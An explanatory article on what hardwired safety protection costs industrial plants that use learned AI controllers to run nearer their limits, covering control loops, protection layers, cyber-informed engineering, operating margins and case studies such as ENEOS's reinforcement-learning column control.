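# What hardwired protection costs plants that use AI to run closer to their limits

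## Fixed protection and learned control in a plant

Hardwired protection is any device or circuit that stops or limits an industrial process through mechanical parts, relays or wiring, without relying on software. Examples include the relief valve on a boiler, the float switch that stops a pump when a tank is full, the trip that shuts off steam to a turbine spinning too fast, and the relay circuit that keeps a furnace's fuel valve closed until its fan is running. Most of these designs are older than the computers that now run the plants.

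NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, defines operational technology as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. Some owners now add learned controllers to this equipment. These controllers get their rule for acting from data or from trial in simulation, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps to those that score well. Much of the saving from a learned controller comes from running the plant closer to its limits, where hardwired protection acts. Security engineers want to keep that protection beneath the AI because no software command can stop it from acting. It costs plant owners money through lost output, unneeded shutdowns, and hardware that must be installed and tested. The dispute is over whether the protection is worth the money and who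 should pay for it.

### One pressure loop and what lies beneath it

In a steel vessel that holds gas under pressure, a transmitter on the wall measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small, rugged industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a target, then opens a valve on the outlet pipe if the pressure is too high or closes it a little if the pressure is too low. The cycle repeats with each new reading, many times a minute.

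This is a control loop. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, gives the standard names for the loop's parts. The pressure is the process variable, the target is the setpoint, and the difference between them is the error. Either an operator or a higher-level loop supplies the setpoint.

The commonest rule for turning the error into a valve movement is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula:

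u = K × [ e + (1/Tᵢ) × ∫e dt + T_d × de/dt ]

Here u is the signal to the valve and e is the error, in this case pressure minus setpoint. The first term depends on the current error, the second on the error accumulated over time, and the third on how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the loop by choosing the gain K, the integral time Tᵢ and the derivative time T_d.

No loop holds the pressure perfectly, and sometimes a valve sticks or a transmitter fails. So designers back up the loop with layers of protection, each acting at a higher pressure than the one before. The figures below are invented for a vessel with a design pressure of 14 bar.

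| Layer | Acts at | What happens | Software in its path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | 10 bar (setpoint) | The outlet valve moves to correct the pressure | Yes |
| Alarm | 11 bar | An operator gets a warning and has to respond | Usually |
| Programmable safety system | 12 bar | A second computer closes the feed valve | Yes |
| Hardwired trip | 13 bar | A relay cuts the current that holds the feed valve open | No |
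| Relief valve | 14 bar | A spring-loaded disc lifts and gas escapes | No |

A trip is an automatic shutdown, or move to a safe state, when a measured value passes a set limit. Two of these layers are trips, one programmable and one hardwired. The programmable trip has its own sensors and logic, and engineers assign each of its functions one of four safety integrity levels, according to how much risk the function has to remove. The hardwired trip is much simpler. Gas pushes a diaphragm against a spring, and at 13 bar the diaphragm opens an electrical contact in series with a relay coil. The relay then cuts the current to the feed valve, and a spring in the valve closes it. A broken wire also closes the valve. Engineers design the trip this way so that the fault stops the plant instead of leaving it unprotected, but it also means that some shutdowns have no cause in the process.

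An interlock uses similar parts to block an action. For example, it might keep current from the feed pump's starter unless the outlet line is open. The relief valve needs no current. A spring holds a disc against an opening in the vessel, and the disc lifts when the pressure in the vessel pushes on it harder than the spring does. When the pressure falls far enough, the spring closes the valve again.

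How much protection the layers add depends on whether they are separate. The British safety regulator, HSE, notes in *Control systems* that control, alarm and protection functions may be independent or may share sensors, logic and utilities. If the PLC and the safety system read the same transmitter, one fault in it disables both.

### Where the learned controller goes

A learned controller either replaces the PID formula or sits above it and adjusts the setpoint. It may have many thousands of fitted weights, whereas the PID formula has three numbers that an engineer can read. Learned control is most attractive where several loops interact, so that changing one valve disturbs other readings and separate PID loops work against each other. The transmitter and the valve stay the same, and in principle the alarm, the safety system, the hardwired trip and the relief valve do too.

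Most industrial AI does not reach even that far down the control hierarchy. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies, sorts uses of AI by their level in that hierarchy. The typical uses are advisory, such as spotting equipment anomalies, predicting maintenance and recommending actions to operators. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing. Large language models appear mainly in the business network, and CISA advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

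The agencies advise caution with AI that acts directly on the process, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. They recommend a human in the loop, thresholds at which the plant switches to a non-AI system, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. These measures are voluntary. Switching from a neural network to a PID formula in the same PLC works well against a bad model, but it doesn't address security engineers' broader concern, an intruder who controls the PLC.

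### Why security engineers want a layer without software

Safety engineers often justify a stack of protective layers by multiplying probabilities. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reviews six methods, including layers of protection analysis. In this method, the analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong and multiplies that by each layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer does not act when the process reaches its limit. If that probability is 0.1 for the alarm, 0.01 for the programmable safety system, 0.1 for the hardwired trip and 0.01 for the relief valve (round figures, again only for illustration), all four fail together one time in a million. If the control loop loses control of the pressure once in ten years, the vessel exceeds its limit with nothing to stop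 it once in ten million years.

This calculation holds only if the layers fail randomly and independently, but an attacker can deliberately disable several at once. Wright and colleagues therefore advise giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach through a digital path, and using the ordinary failure odds only for safeguards that can't be reached this way. With no credit, the alarm and the programmable safety system each have a failure probability of 1. The chance that an attack on the loop ends in overpressure then rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and all of the remaining protection comes from the relay and the spring, without which the chance would be 1.

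According to Lampe and Gold, an intruder can attack the loop in three places, by feeding the controller false readings, rewriting its algorithm, or altering the command on its way to the valve. With a false reading, the screen shows a steady 10 bar while the pressure in the vessel climbs to 13, and any safety system that shares the transmitter does not act. The hardwired pressure switch responds directly to the gas pressure, so the false reading does not affect it.

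Idaho National Laboratory has built a method around this worst case, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), for finding the worst outcomes a cyberattack could cause and engineering them out. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to assume an attacker who is already inside, holds every credential, understands the process and has the equipment and expertise to exploit it. Firewalls and passwords offer no protection under that assumption. The assumption deliberately sets likelihood aside so that people look at consequences, but it also makes nearly any hardwired device look worth having if its cost is ignored.

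The label "hardwired" can be misleading, though. A pressure transmitter once only put out a current of 4 to 20 milliamps. Lampe and Gold point out that a modern one may have configurable ranges, diagnostics and digital calibration through the vendor's software. A relay trip that takes its signal from such an instrument has software in its path, even if the rest of the circuit is hardwired.

"Engineered control" is a broader term in this literature than "hardwired protection." Conklin, in *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation*, defines engineered controls as design features that remove avenues of attack or limit the consequences, in contrast to tools such as firewalls and encryption, which guard data and networks. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, which summarizes a database of these controls, describes them as acting at both the physical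 and algorithmic levels. Control code that resists manipulated inputs therefore qualifies. Lampe and Gold acknowledge that such code is still open to attack through the supply chain, a vulnerability that a device without code removes.

### Protections and mitigations

CCE has four phases. The team ranks the events that would do the organisation most harm, maps the systems behind them, works out what an attacker would need, and then tries to rule out the physical effect. *CCE Phase 4* (Miller and Freeman, 2020) distinguishes protections from mitigations, and much of the cost argument depends on this distinction. A protection makes it impossible to cause the event by cyber means. A mitigation leaves the event possible but makes the attack harder or helps the organisation to detect it, respond to it or recover from it.

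Their example is a liquid storage tank. A PLC controls the pump that fills it, and the protection must prevent an overflow. They add a separate float switch that physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the liquid lifts the float. Even if an intruder commands the pump to run continuously and falsifies the level on every screen, the pump still stops when the liquid lifts the float.

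Miller and Freeman take their example of a mitigation from Ukraine. Months before the power outages of December 2015, at least one power company there detected an intruder in its corporate network and took corrective action. This failed to shut the intruder out, but Miller and Freeman think the trouble it caused the intruder may have spared the company from the attack. A mitigation can therefore be valuable, but how valuable depends on how patient the attacker is and whether the defender is lucky.

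The float switch prevents an attacker from causing the overflow by cyber means alone, but Freeman and colleagues ask teams to imagine an attacker who also has physical access and could tie the float down. Floats also stick on their own. And an attacker who cannot make the tank overflow can still stop production by filling it to the float. Lampe and Gold say that shutdowns in general may reward an attacker who wants disruption, and they suggest that a plant should sometimes keep running in a reduced mode instead.

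Miller and Freeman accept that a protection is sometimes impossible and sometimes undesirable for other reasons. They also warn that a design change can bring new risks. Before any change, they ask for a thorough cost-benefit analysis that includes the burden of installing and maintaining it.

### Three forms and their usual costs

Lampe and Gold describe three general ways to put physical logic into a loop: direct replacement, redundancy and boundary mechanisms. They don't estimate the cost of any of them, so the costs below are inferred from how the devices work.

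Direct replacement substitutes physical logic for some or all of the digital logic in a control loop, usually making the plant less flexible. Lampe and Gold's discussion of pump motors illustrates this, although they present it as an example of simplifying a design. Many pumps run from a variable frequency drive, which saves energy by changing the motor's speed. Newer drives often take their settings from a software tool, so an attacker could change them through a maintenance contract. The engineer could instead choose a drive with small physical switches on its case, or connect the motor straight to the supply through a plain starter. A plain starter has no settings to corrupt, but it runs the motor at only one speed, so the plant loses the energy saving and a learned controller has no speed to adjust.

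Redundancy keeps the digital logic and adds physical logic alongside it. The two may be combined through a logical AND or OR, or one may take over when the other fails. Suppose the feed pump runs only if the PLC and a pressure switch both permit it. An intruder in the PLC cannot then override the switch, but could under an OR, where either device can keep the pump running. The plant must pay for a second sensor, a relay, cabling, and a technician to test them. Two devices can also now stop the pump by mistake. Adding a third sensor and requiring two of the three to agree before the plant trips reduces that problem, but costs more.

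With a boundary mechanism, software controls the plant within a range and a physical device enforces the limit. A relief valve is the simplest example. The owner gives up part of the range because the alarm at 11 bar, the trips at 12 and 13, and the relief valve at 14 must be far enough apart that ordinary fluctuations don't set off one after another. The setpoint therefore ends up well below the pressure the steel could bear. A stronger vessel would recover some of that range, and Lampe and Gold count the strength of the containment among the things an engineer can change, but thicker steel costs money too.

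Real devices often combine these forms. The float switch checks a boundary, and because it is in series with the PLC's command to the pump, it also works as a redundant AND. The owner therefore needs a little extra equipment and loses a little usable tank capacity.

For a plant with a learned controller, the largest cost of hardwired protection may be the operating margin, the gap between the value at which the plant runs and the value at which protection acts. This cost is not invoiced, but the plant loses output or uses extra energy every hour because of the margin. Trips that prevented no harm also interrupt production and require a restart. A controller that runs nearer the limit may trigger the protection more often, and each real demand is another chance for the device to fail. Plants that never had the hardware must also install it and test it for as long as they run.

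The owner pays most of this. The loss that the protection guards against may never happen, but if it does, part of it falls on people who had no say, such as the tank's neighbours or a grid's customers. Freeman and colleagues' sample scoring rates safety and the area affected separately from cost. Its cost criterion covers the organisation's direct losses and the expense of restoration, but leaves out legal and other reparations. An owner who looked only at the cost score would therefore find the float switch more expensive than it is for everyone combined.

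## The gap between where a plant runs and where it is stopped

Hardwired protection accounts for only part of the gap between where a plant runs and what its equipment could bear. An owner who took out every relay and relief valve would still have to keep some distance from the limit.

The gap has four parts. The first is back-off, the room the owner leaves because the controlled value fluctuates. The second is the extra room operators often add out of caution. The third is the room protective devices need because instruments have errors and a relief valve may leak when the pressure gets close to its setting. The fourth is the design margin, the strength the equipment has beyond its stated limit.

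A hypothetical vessel, simpler than the 14-bar one described earlier, shows what each part costs. Its design pressure is 10 bar, and its relief valve opens at that pressure. A hardwired trip closes the feed at 9.0 bar. The controller holds the pressure around a setpoint of 8.5 bar, with a standard deviation of 0.10 bar. Each extra bar of operating pressure would earn the owner $400,000 a year.

| Part of the gap | In the vessel | Who or what can shrink it |
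|---|---|---|
| Back-off | 8.5 to 9.0 bar | A better controller, sensor or control valve |
| Operators' caution | None at first | Operators and managers, or software that picks the setpoint |
| Space for protective devices | 9.0 to 10.0 bar | A more accurate instrument or a tighter relief valve |
| Design margin | Above 10 bar | The vessel's designer, within the pressure-vessel code |

### Back-off and the price of a bar

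Two short formulas put a number on the margin:

back-off = k × σ

yearly cost of margin = shadow price × width

Here σ is the standard deviation and k is how many standard deviations the owner wants between the setpoint and the limit. The shadow price is the extra profit from relaxing a limit by one unit, which is $400,000 per bar per year. With k = 5, the back-off is 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 bar, which costs $200,000 a year. The 1 bar between the trip and the relief setting costs another $400,000 a year.

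A better controller reduces σ, and the owner can then raise the setpoint without crossing the limit more often. Call the setpoint m and the limit L. If the readings follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the share of them above the limit is

share above L = 1 − Φ((L − m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The setpoint and the fluctuation affect the result only through the ratio (L − m)/σ. Setting that ratio equal to k gives m = L − kσ. If σ falls by half, the owner can halve the distance L − m as well, and the share above the limit stays the same. In the vessel the back-off shrinks from 0.50 to 0.25 bar, the setpoint rises from 8.50 to 8.75, and the owner earns 0.25 × $400,000 = $100,000 more a year.

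This argument holds for any distribution, not just a bell curve, provided the new controller shrinks all deviations in the same proportion. But a controller might smooth small everyday fluctuations without reducing the large swings that follow a pump failure. The standard deviation would fall, the owner would raise the setpoint, and the large swings would cross the limit more often than before. A learned controller could plausibly have this weakness if its training data came from months of ordinary running with few upsets.

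The right k depends on what happens when a reading crosses the limit. In *Assessment of Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control Through Variance/Constraint Tuning*, Xu, Huang and Tamayo use two standard deviations and accept that about 5% of readings fall outside the permitted range. They argue that a plant which never crosses such a limit is too conservative. That makes sense for product quality, where a brief excursion may do little harm. Control Engineering's *Profitable Process Control* uses three, which leaves about 0.14% of readings above the limit. Neither would suit a trip, because a single reading above 9.0 bar can stop the vessel. At k = 5, a normal distribution would have about one reading in 3.5 million above the limit, but real plants reach their limits more often than that.

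In Control Engineering's own example, a variable has a setpoint of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a limit of 1.6. A better control system halves the standard deviation, and the engineer raises the setpoint by 0.2, although the rule would allow 0.3. The variable then crosses the limit less often than before. Control Engineering also warns that variation in practice is never normally distributed and that control usually gets harder near a constraint. A valve may have little travel left, for instance, or the process may respond more sharply to each adjustment. So a standard deviation measured at the old setpoint may not hold at the new one. If σ fell to 0.05 bar at 8.5 bar but rose to 0.06 bar closer to the trip, the vessel could run at only 8.70 bar, and the gain would be $80,000 instead of $100,000.

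Sometimes a steadier process is worth more than the formula suggests. In Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* (2025), the engineer R. Russell Rhinehart describes a distillation column with an equipment limit of 38.5 on its pressure (he gives no units). The owner wants to stay below 37.5 and so holds the setpoint at 35.5, roughly three standard deviations below that. But the lowest pressure, about 33.5, limits production, because the column floods at a lower vapour rate when the pressure drops. Tighter control raises the average pressure and reduces the dips below it, which brings the lowest pressure up to about 36. Rhinehart says this permits about 25% more vapour. That looks high, since he also says the flooding rate follows the square root of pressure, and a simple square-root law would give less than 4%. His column is an illustration, and an owner would need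 the real flooding curve before relying on either number.

### When a limit has no price

The shadow price is the harder of the two inputs to estimate. An engineer can estimate it by calculating the plant's profit at two nearby setpoints and dividing the difference in profit by the distance between the setpoints. Many plants already have software that does something similar. Model predictive control uses a model of the process to calculate the next control moves, and industrial versions usually include an optimiser that searches for the most profitable steady state within the limits.

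Most limits have a shadow price of zero because something else holds the plant back first. Xu and colleagues examined a model predictive controller with 41 output variables and 15 inputs on an industrial unit that removes sulphur and nitrogen from gas oil. They recorded all the variables every 15 seconds for about 26.5 hours. Relaxing the limits affected profit for only 11 of the outputs and four of the inputs. Paying to widen any of the other limits would have earned the owner nothing, at least under the conditions during that period.

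A price can also drop to zero partway through a change. If the compressor that feeds the invented vessel could deliver no more than 8.6 bar, halving σ would earn $40,000, and the room this opened above 8.6 bar would add nothing.

Control Engineering gives an example of how easily savings can be credited to the wrong limit. Its illustrative reactor earns about $40 million more a year with an optimiser running. The optimiser lowers the product's composition and temperature to just above their specification limits, which is the kind of gain the back-off formula describes. It also raises production from 100 to about 185 gallons a minute. Profit per gallon rises by less than 2%, so the higher production rate accounts for about 96% of the gain. Nothing in the example suggests that the composition or temperature limits had kept production down.

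### Caution

Operators often run further from the limit than the fluctuations require. Control Global's *Extending Process Control Benefits Analysis Tips* attributes this to past incidents and gaps in process knowledge, and adds that operators have little reason to change when nobody shows them what the extra margin costs. Poor instruments make the problem worse. Thermocouples and pH electrodes drift, so operators find by experience a setpoint that compensates for the error, and they have to find a new one when the sensor is replaced.

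Suppose the vessel tripped last spring and every shift has held it at 8.3 bar since. The extra 0.2 bar costs $80,000 a year, or about $9 an hour. A manager could recover that money by showing the operators the figure and a record of how steady the pressure has been. An optimiser or a learned controller could also recover it by taking over the choice of setpoint.

Control Global suggests that removing this kind of caution may be worth more than reducing the fluctuations. Xu and colleagues' data suggest the opposite, at least for their unit. They calculated that moving the averages as close to the limits as the two-sigma rule allowed, with the existing fluctuations, would capture only 6.7% of what the unit could gain if its variables didn't fluctuate at all. The best controller possible in theory would have captured about 95% of that gain, though plants seldom use it.

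The two findings are compatible. An optimiser was already choosing the setpoints on the gas oil unit, so there was little caution left to remove. There could be much more at a plant where people choose the setpoints. This matters when an owner compares a learned controller with the system it replaces, because an ordinary optimiser or a conversation with the operators might have produced some of the same improvement.

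### What a relief valve needs

The one-bar gap between the vessel's trip and its relief setting exists largely because of how a spring-loaded valve works. The spring pushes on the disc with a fixed force, while the gas pushes back in proportion to its pressure, and the two forces are equal at the set pressure. Running closer to that pressure makes the plant more profitable but weakens the valve's seal. At 90% of the set pressure, only a tenth of the spring's force still holds the disc against its seat, and at 95% only a twentieth.

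Makers normally test a relief valve for leaks at 90% of its set pressure, according to the manufacturer Pentair's relief valve handbook (2012). A valve with a metal seat may leak slightly in this test, up to 40 bubbles a minute (about 17 litres a day) for a small valve at moderate pressure. A valve with a soft seat, made of rubber or plastic, must not leak at all. Some soft-seated designs let the plant run at 95% of the set pressure, but soft seats don't suit every temperature or chemical.

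Leakage is only one reason for the space. Pentair gives the usual tolerance on the set pressure as plus or minus 3%, so a 10-bar valve may open anywhere between 9.7 and 10.3 bar. The trip must act early enough for the feed valve to close before the pressure reaches that range, and the pressure switch that starts the trip also has an error. Once the relief valve has opened, it typically stays open until the pressure falls 7 to 10% below the setting, which is 9.0 to 9.3 bar for this vessel. Some valves with no way to adjust the closing pressure stay open until the pressure is 20% or more below the setting, which here would be 8.0 bar or lower. With such a valve, a vessel that returned to 8.5 bar after an upset would keep venting gas.

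Other devices need different amounts of space:

- In a pilot-operated valve, the vessel's own pressure holds the main valve shut until a small pilot valve releases it. The seal therefore doesn't weaken as the pressure rises, and PetroWiki describes these valves as shutting tightly with very narrow margins between operating and set pressure. It recommends them for clean fluids within their temperature limits.
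- A rupture disc is a membrane that bursts at a chosen pressure and has to be replaced afterwards. It doesn't leak while it is intact, so some owners put one underneath a spring-loaded valve. The American pressure-vessel code then cuts the valve's rated capacity by 10% unless someone has tested the pair together. How close a plant can run to the bursting pressure depends on the type of disc, and the owner has to get that ratio from its maker.
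- Storage tanks with thin roofs often use a weighted plate in place of a spring. Pentair says that a well-maintained one seals up to about 75% of its setting. It may also need twice its set pressure before it opens fully, so the owner has to choose a low setting or pay for a stronger tank.

The designer set the vessel's trip at 9.0 bar so that the plant never runs at pressures where a metal-seated relief valve might leak. If the owner fits a valve that tolerates 95% of its set pressure, the trip can move to 9.5 bar and the setpoint to 9.0, for a gain of 0.5 × $400,000 = $200,000 a year. But the relief valve might open at 9.7 bar, so the trip then has to stop a pressure rise within 0.2 bar instead of 0.7. The valve also has to close again above 9.0 bar. If the vessel's pressure climbs quickly, the owner might get only part of the $200,000, or none of it.

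### What removing the protection would add

| Arrangement | Limit (bar) | Back-off (bar) | Setpoint (bar) | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 9.0 | 0.50 | 8.50 | – |
| σ halved | 9.0 | 0.25 | 8.75 | $100,000 |
| 95% relief valve | 9.5 | 0.50 | 9.00 | $200,000 |
| Both | 9.5 | 0.25 | 9.25 | $300,000 |
| Both, then all protection removed | 10.0 | 0.25 | 9.75 | $500,000 |

With both improvements in place, removing the trip and the relief valve would let the owner treat the design pressure as the limit. That would gain at most the last 0.5 bar, worth $200,000 a year, because the vessel is no stronger than before.

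Even this figure assumes that the owner would keep k at 5. With a trip in place, a plant that crosses the limit loses some production, but without one, the steel is under more pressure than its design allows and nothing stops the pressure from rising further. A sensible owner would therefore want more room. At k = 10, the back-off would return to 0.5 bar, the setpoint would be 9.5 bar, and the owner would lose half of the $200,000.

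The learned controller earns its $100,000 without any change to the protection, though what such controllers have saved in real plants is a separate question. As control improves, the protection takes up a larger share of the remaining margin. As built, the devices take up 1.0 of the 1.5 bar between the setpoint and the design pressure, or two-thirds. Once σ has halved, they take up 1.0 of 1.25 bar, or 80%. An owner who already has a good controller will therefore find that most of the margin left to cut is taken up by the trip and the relief valve. Xu and colleagues' method could encourage cutting it, because the method treats reducing fluctuation and widening the limit as two routes to the same profit and has no term for what the limit protects.

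The vessel can withstand more than 10 bar. The American code lets the pressure rise 10% above the maximum allowable working pressure, to 11 bar here, while a single relief valve is discharging. European rules require a pressure test at no less than 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure, or 14.3 bar. The plant can't use this margin for production, because the code doesn't let the owner set a single relief valve above the maximum allowable working pressure.

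One fairly cheap way to get some of it back is to have an engineer calculate the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure from the actual thickness of the metal. Pentair notes that this pressure is normally higher than the design pressure, but that the two count as equal if nobody has done the calculation. If the result were 10.4 bar, the owner could reset the relief valve and move everything below it up by about the same amount. Otherwise, a higher limit requires thicker steel.

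### Reactors and the flow of feedwater

Nuclear power stations have recovered part of this kind of gap by measuring better. A reactor's licence caps its thermal power, the heat it produces, which operators can't measure directly. They calculate it from the water that enters the steam generators or the reactor vessel:

thermal power ≈ feedwater flow × heat gained per kilogram

A 1% error in the flow therefore produces an error of about 1% in the power. US safety analysts traditionally allowed for such errors by assuming that the reactor was running 2% above its licensed power when an accident began. Nuclear Engineering International describes feedwater flow as the least reliable input over time, because the usual meter, a narrowed section of pipe called a venturi, is hard to maintain.

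If a better meter has an uncertainty of u, the licensed power can go up until the new power plus its uncertainty reaches the level that the analysts had already assumed:

new power × (1 + u) = old power × 1.02

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the result a measurement uncertainty recapture uprate. NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* says these raise power by less than 2%. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the NRC allowed two reactors to go from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts of heat each. If the analysts had assumed 4,030 megawatts, which is 2% above the old limit, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.35% for the new measurement. One reactor at Catawba in South Carolina went from 1,167 to 1,187 megawatts of electrical capacity, mainly because feedwater flow was measured more accurately, according to Power Magazine.

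The owners gained this output without removing a trip. They reduced the measurement error, which is one of the things the protection margin has to cover, and did not change the reactor's physical limits. They still had to show that the plant was safe at the higher power. The NRC requires accident analyses to represent the new power level before the uprate takes effect. Raising full power also brings it closer to any trip whose setting has not changed, so the owner has to check that the back-off is still sufficient.

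A plant can keep the gain only if the measurement is as accurate as its maker claims. In January 2004 the NRC approved an increase at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Westinghouse then told the utility that it could not use the increase because the ultrasonic flowmeter might be inaccurate. In May, before it had used the new limit, the utility asked for the old one back. If the error had come to light later, the reactor could have been running above the power its safety case allowed while every control room instrument showed a normal value.

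Software may do some of what a new meter does. The utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute has proposed data validation and reconciliation, which adjusts many imperfect readings until they agree with one another and with conservation of mass and energy. The NRC (2023) sent the institute its final safety evaluation of the method.

The NRC's other categories draw on the equipment's design margin. A "stretch" uprate can reach about 7%, depending on how much margin the designers left in that plant. This is more than three times the most that better measurement can add, but it isn't available at every plant.

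### Relays and the weather on a power line

A power line's limit changes with the weather. Current heats the wire and makes it sag, while wind or cold air cools it, so a line can carry more on a cold night than on a hot afternoon. Utilities have usually ignored most of this variation. The US energy regulator, FERC, says that line ratings are typically based on conservative assumptions about worst-case weather. Engineers have built into the ratings the same kind of caution that operators show.

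In December 2021 FERC issued Order 881, which gave transmission companies until July 2025 to start adjusting their line ratings to the air temperature. As MRO's *Understanding the Requirements of FERC Order 881* explains, they must recalculate near-term ratings at least hourly and leave out the sun's heat at night. Fully dynamic ratings can also account for conditions such as wind.

A cooler wire doesn't always mean a higher limit for the line, though. PJM's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings Order No. 881 Compliance Filing* (2022), from a large US grid operator, defines a rating as the most that a line can transfer given all of its relevant equipment, including circuit breakers and transformers, as well as the voltage and stability limits of the system. In effect the usable rating is the smallest of several numbers:

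usable rating = min(wire, breaker, transformer, system limits, relay)

The relay disconnects the line when the current and voltage look like those of a short circuit, and a very heavy load can look similar. If the weather raises the wire's rating far enough, the relay's setting becomes the lowest limit, and the relay would trip a healthy line before the wire got too hot.

Engineers can raise the setting only so far, because a distant or weak short circuit may draw little more current than a heavy load, and a relay with a very high setting would miss it. NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* (2023), from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, lists 13 criteria that owners can choose from so that their relays don't restrict the line, and requires that the relays still detect every fault. MRO, which oversees reliability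 in part of that grid, says only that higher ratings "may require" utilities to revisit their settings. If a relay is already set well above the load, its setting doesn't need to change. FERC's follow-up order requires companies to check this, according to Burns & McDonnell's *FERC Order 881 Sets New Standard for Transparency and Transmission Asset Utilization*.

An English utility, Central Networks, dealt with this by letting the relay's limit follow the weather. New wind farms near Skegness were going to send more power down a 132-kilovolt line to Boston, in Lincolnshire, than its fixed ratings allowed. The ratings were 433 amps in summer and 539 in winter, or about 99 and 123 megavolt-amperes for each of the line's two circuits. A relay that held the line to the summer figure all year would leave 24 megavolt-amperes per circuit unused in winter, and more on windy days. T&D World's *More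 Wind, More Power, More Line Capacity* describes how the utility put this dynamic rating into both its control centre and its protection relays. Engineers enter the wire's properties, and the relay calculates heating and cooling and compares the current with up to six thresholds, each with its own time delay.

The utility got its capacity back, but a relay that does these calculations is no longer hardwired protection. It runs software and depends on a temperature reading, so an intruder who could change either one could raise the limit on a hot day. A separate fixed relay, set just above the highest current the wire can carry in cold weather, would limit the damage. It would not stop a current that was too high for hot weather but below the cold-weather limit.

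## What learned controllers have saved with protection in place

In the invented vessel, steadier control earned the owner $100,000 a year while the trip and the relief valve stayed where they were. Some real plants and buildings have also cut costs with learned controllers while leaving their protection switched on. But most of the figures come from companies that built or sold the controllers, and independent measurements are rare. Much of the saving also has little to do with running near a limit.

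### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant to separate butadiene from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The column runs on waste heat and steam, and the steam costs money. Two valves affect both the heat supply and the level of liquid in the column. If the level drifts, the quality of the butadiene can fall.

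Staff had tried to automate these valves with the plant's distributed control system, the network of computers that runs its ordinary loops. They had also tried advanced process control, software that coordinates several loops at once, usually by model predictive control. Neither coped well with changes in the weather, staff explain in *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account from Yokogawa, the Japanese company that later supplied the AI. So operators moved the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

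The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained a reinforcement-learning program on it. Engineers then checked what the program did. If they couldn't explain its behaviour or see how it would save energy, they sent it back for more training. For the next six months the program only recommended valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted.

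The controller moved the valves itself continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. One manager remembers several calls from operators during those weeks asking whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. After a maintenance shutdown, it was restarted and ran for about a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years.

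ENEOS and Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller cut steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in their joint statement, the figure covers only the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be much less than all the steam the column uses. If it were a quarter of the total, the column would be saving 10%. The companies gave no figure in tonnes or yen, so outsiders can't work out how much money the controller saves in a year.

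The comparison is also with operators working by hand. That is fair for this column, since nothing else had worked, but it would overstate the controller's benefit on a column with good automatic control. ENEOS chose this column because other methods had failed there. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa users' conference, covered by Control Global, that the company didn't want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

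Engineers set rule-based limits on the controller's actions, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active throughout. Operators could stop the AI at any time and return to the ordinary control system. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The case shows that a learned controller can save energy with a plant's existing protection in place, but neither company says which interlocks are relays and which are software, so we don't know how much of that protection was hardwired.

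Nobody reports moving a trip point. The saving comes from better coordination of the two valves, which lets the column use more waste heat and less steam. The staff point out that the controller can work both valves at once, which one person can't. It holds the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to get that down to 2%.

In its 2023 statement, Yokogawa said the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. But in a later account, it said a new, more stable version of the model started up in April 2022, after a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but a buyer should still ask how often the model needs work and who pays for it.

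### The gas plant at Fadhili

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has since put the same kind of controller on a unit at its Fadhili gas plant. The unit washes acid gases out of natural gas with a liquid called amine, then uses steam to drive the gases out of the amine so it can be reused. In early results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025).

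Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* and Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* give the same numbers. All three reports use the companies' own figures, so they amount to one claim. The companies were still evaluating the project in detail when they announced it.

As at Yokkaichi, the agents trained on a simulator and took over in stages, and the plant kept its existing safety functions. Engineer Live adds that the interlocks remained intact.

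This saving may fit the back-off formula better than Yokkaichi's does. A plant that circulates less amine removes less acid gas, so the treated gas moves closer to its purity limit. Operators can allow that only if the purity is steady. But this limit protects the customer's gas, and briefly exceeding it does not have the same consequences as overpressure in a vessel.

### Google's narrower range

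Google's first AI system for data-centre cooling recommended settings, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling.

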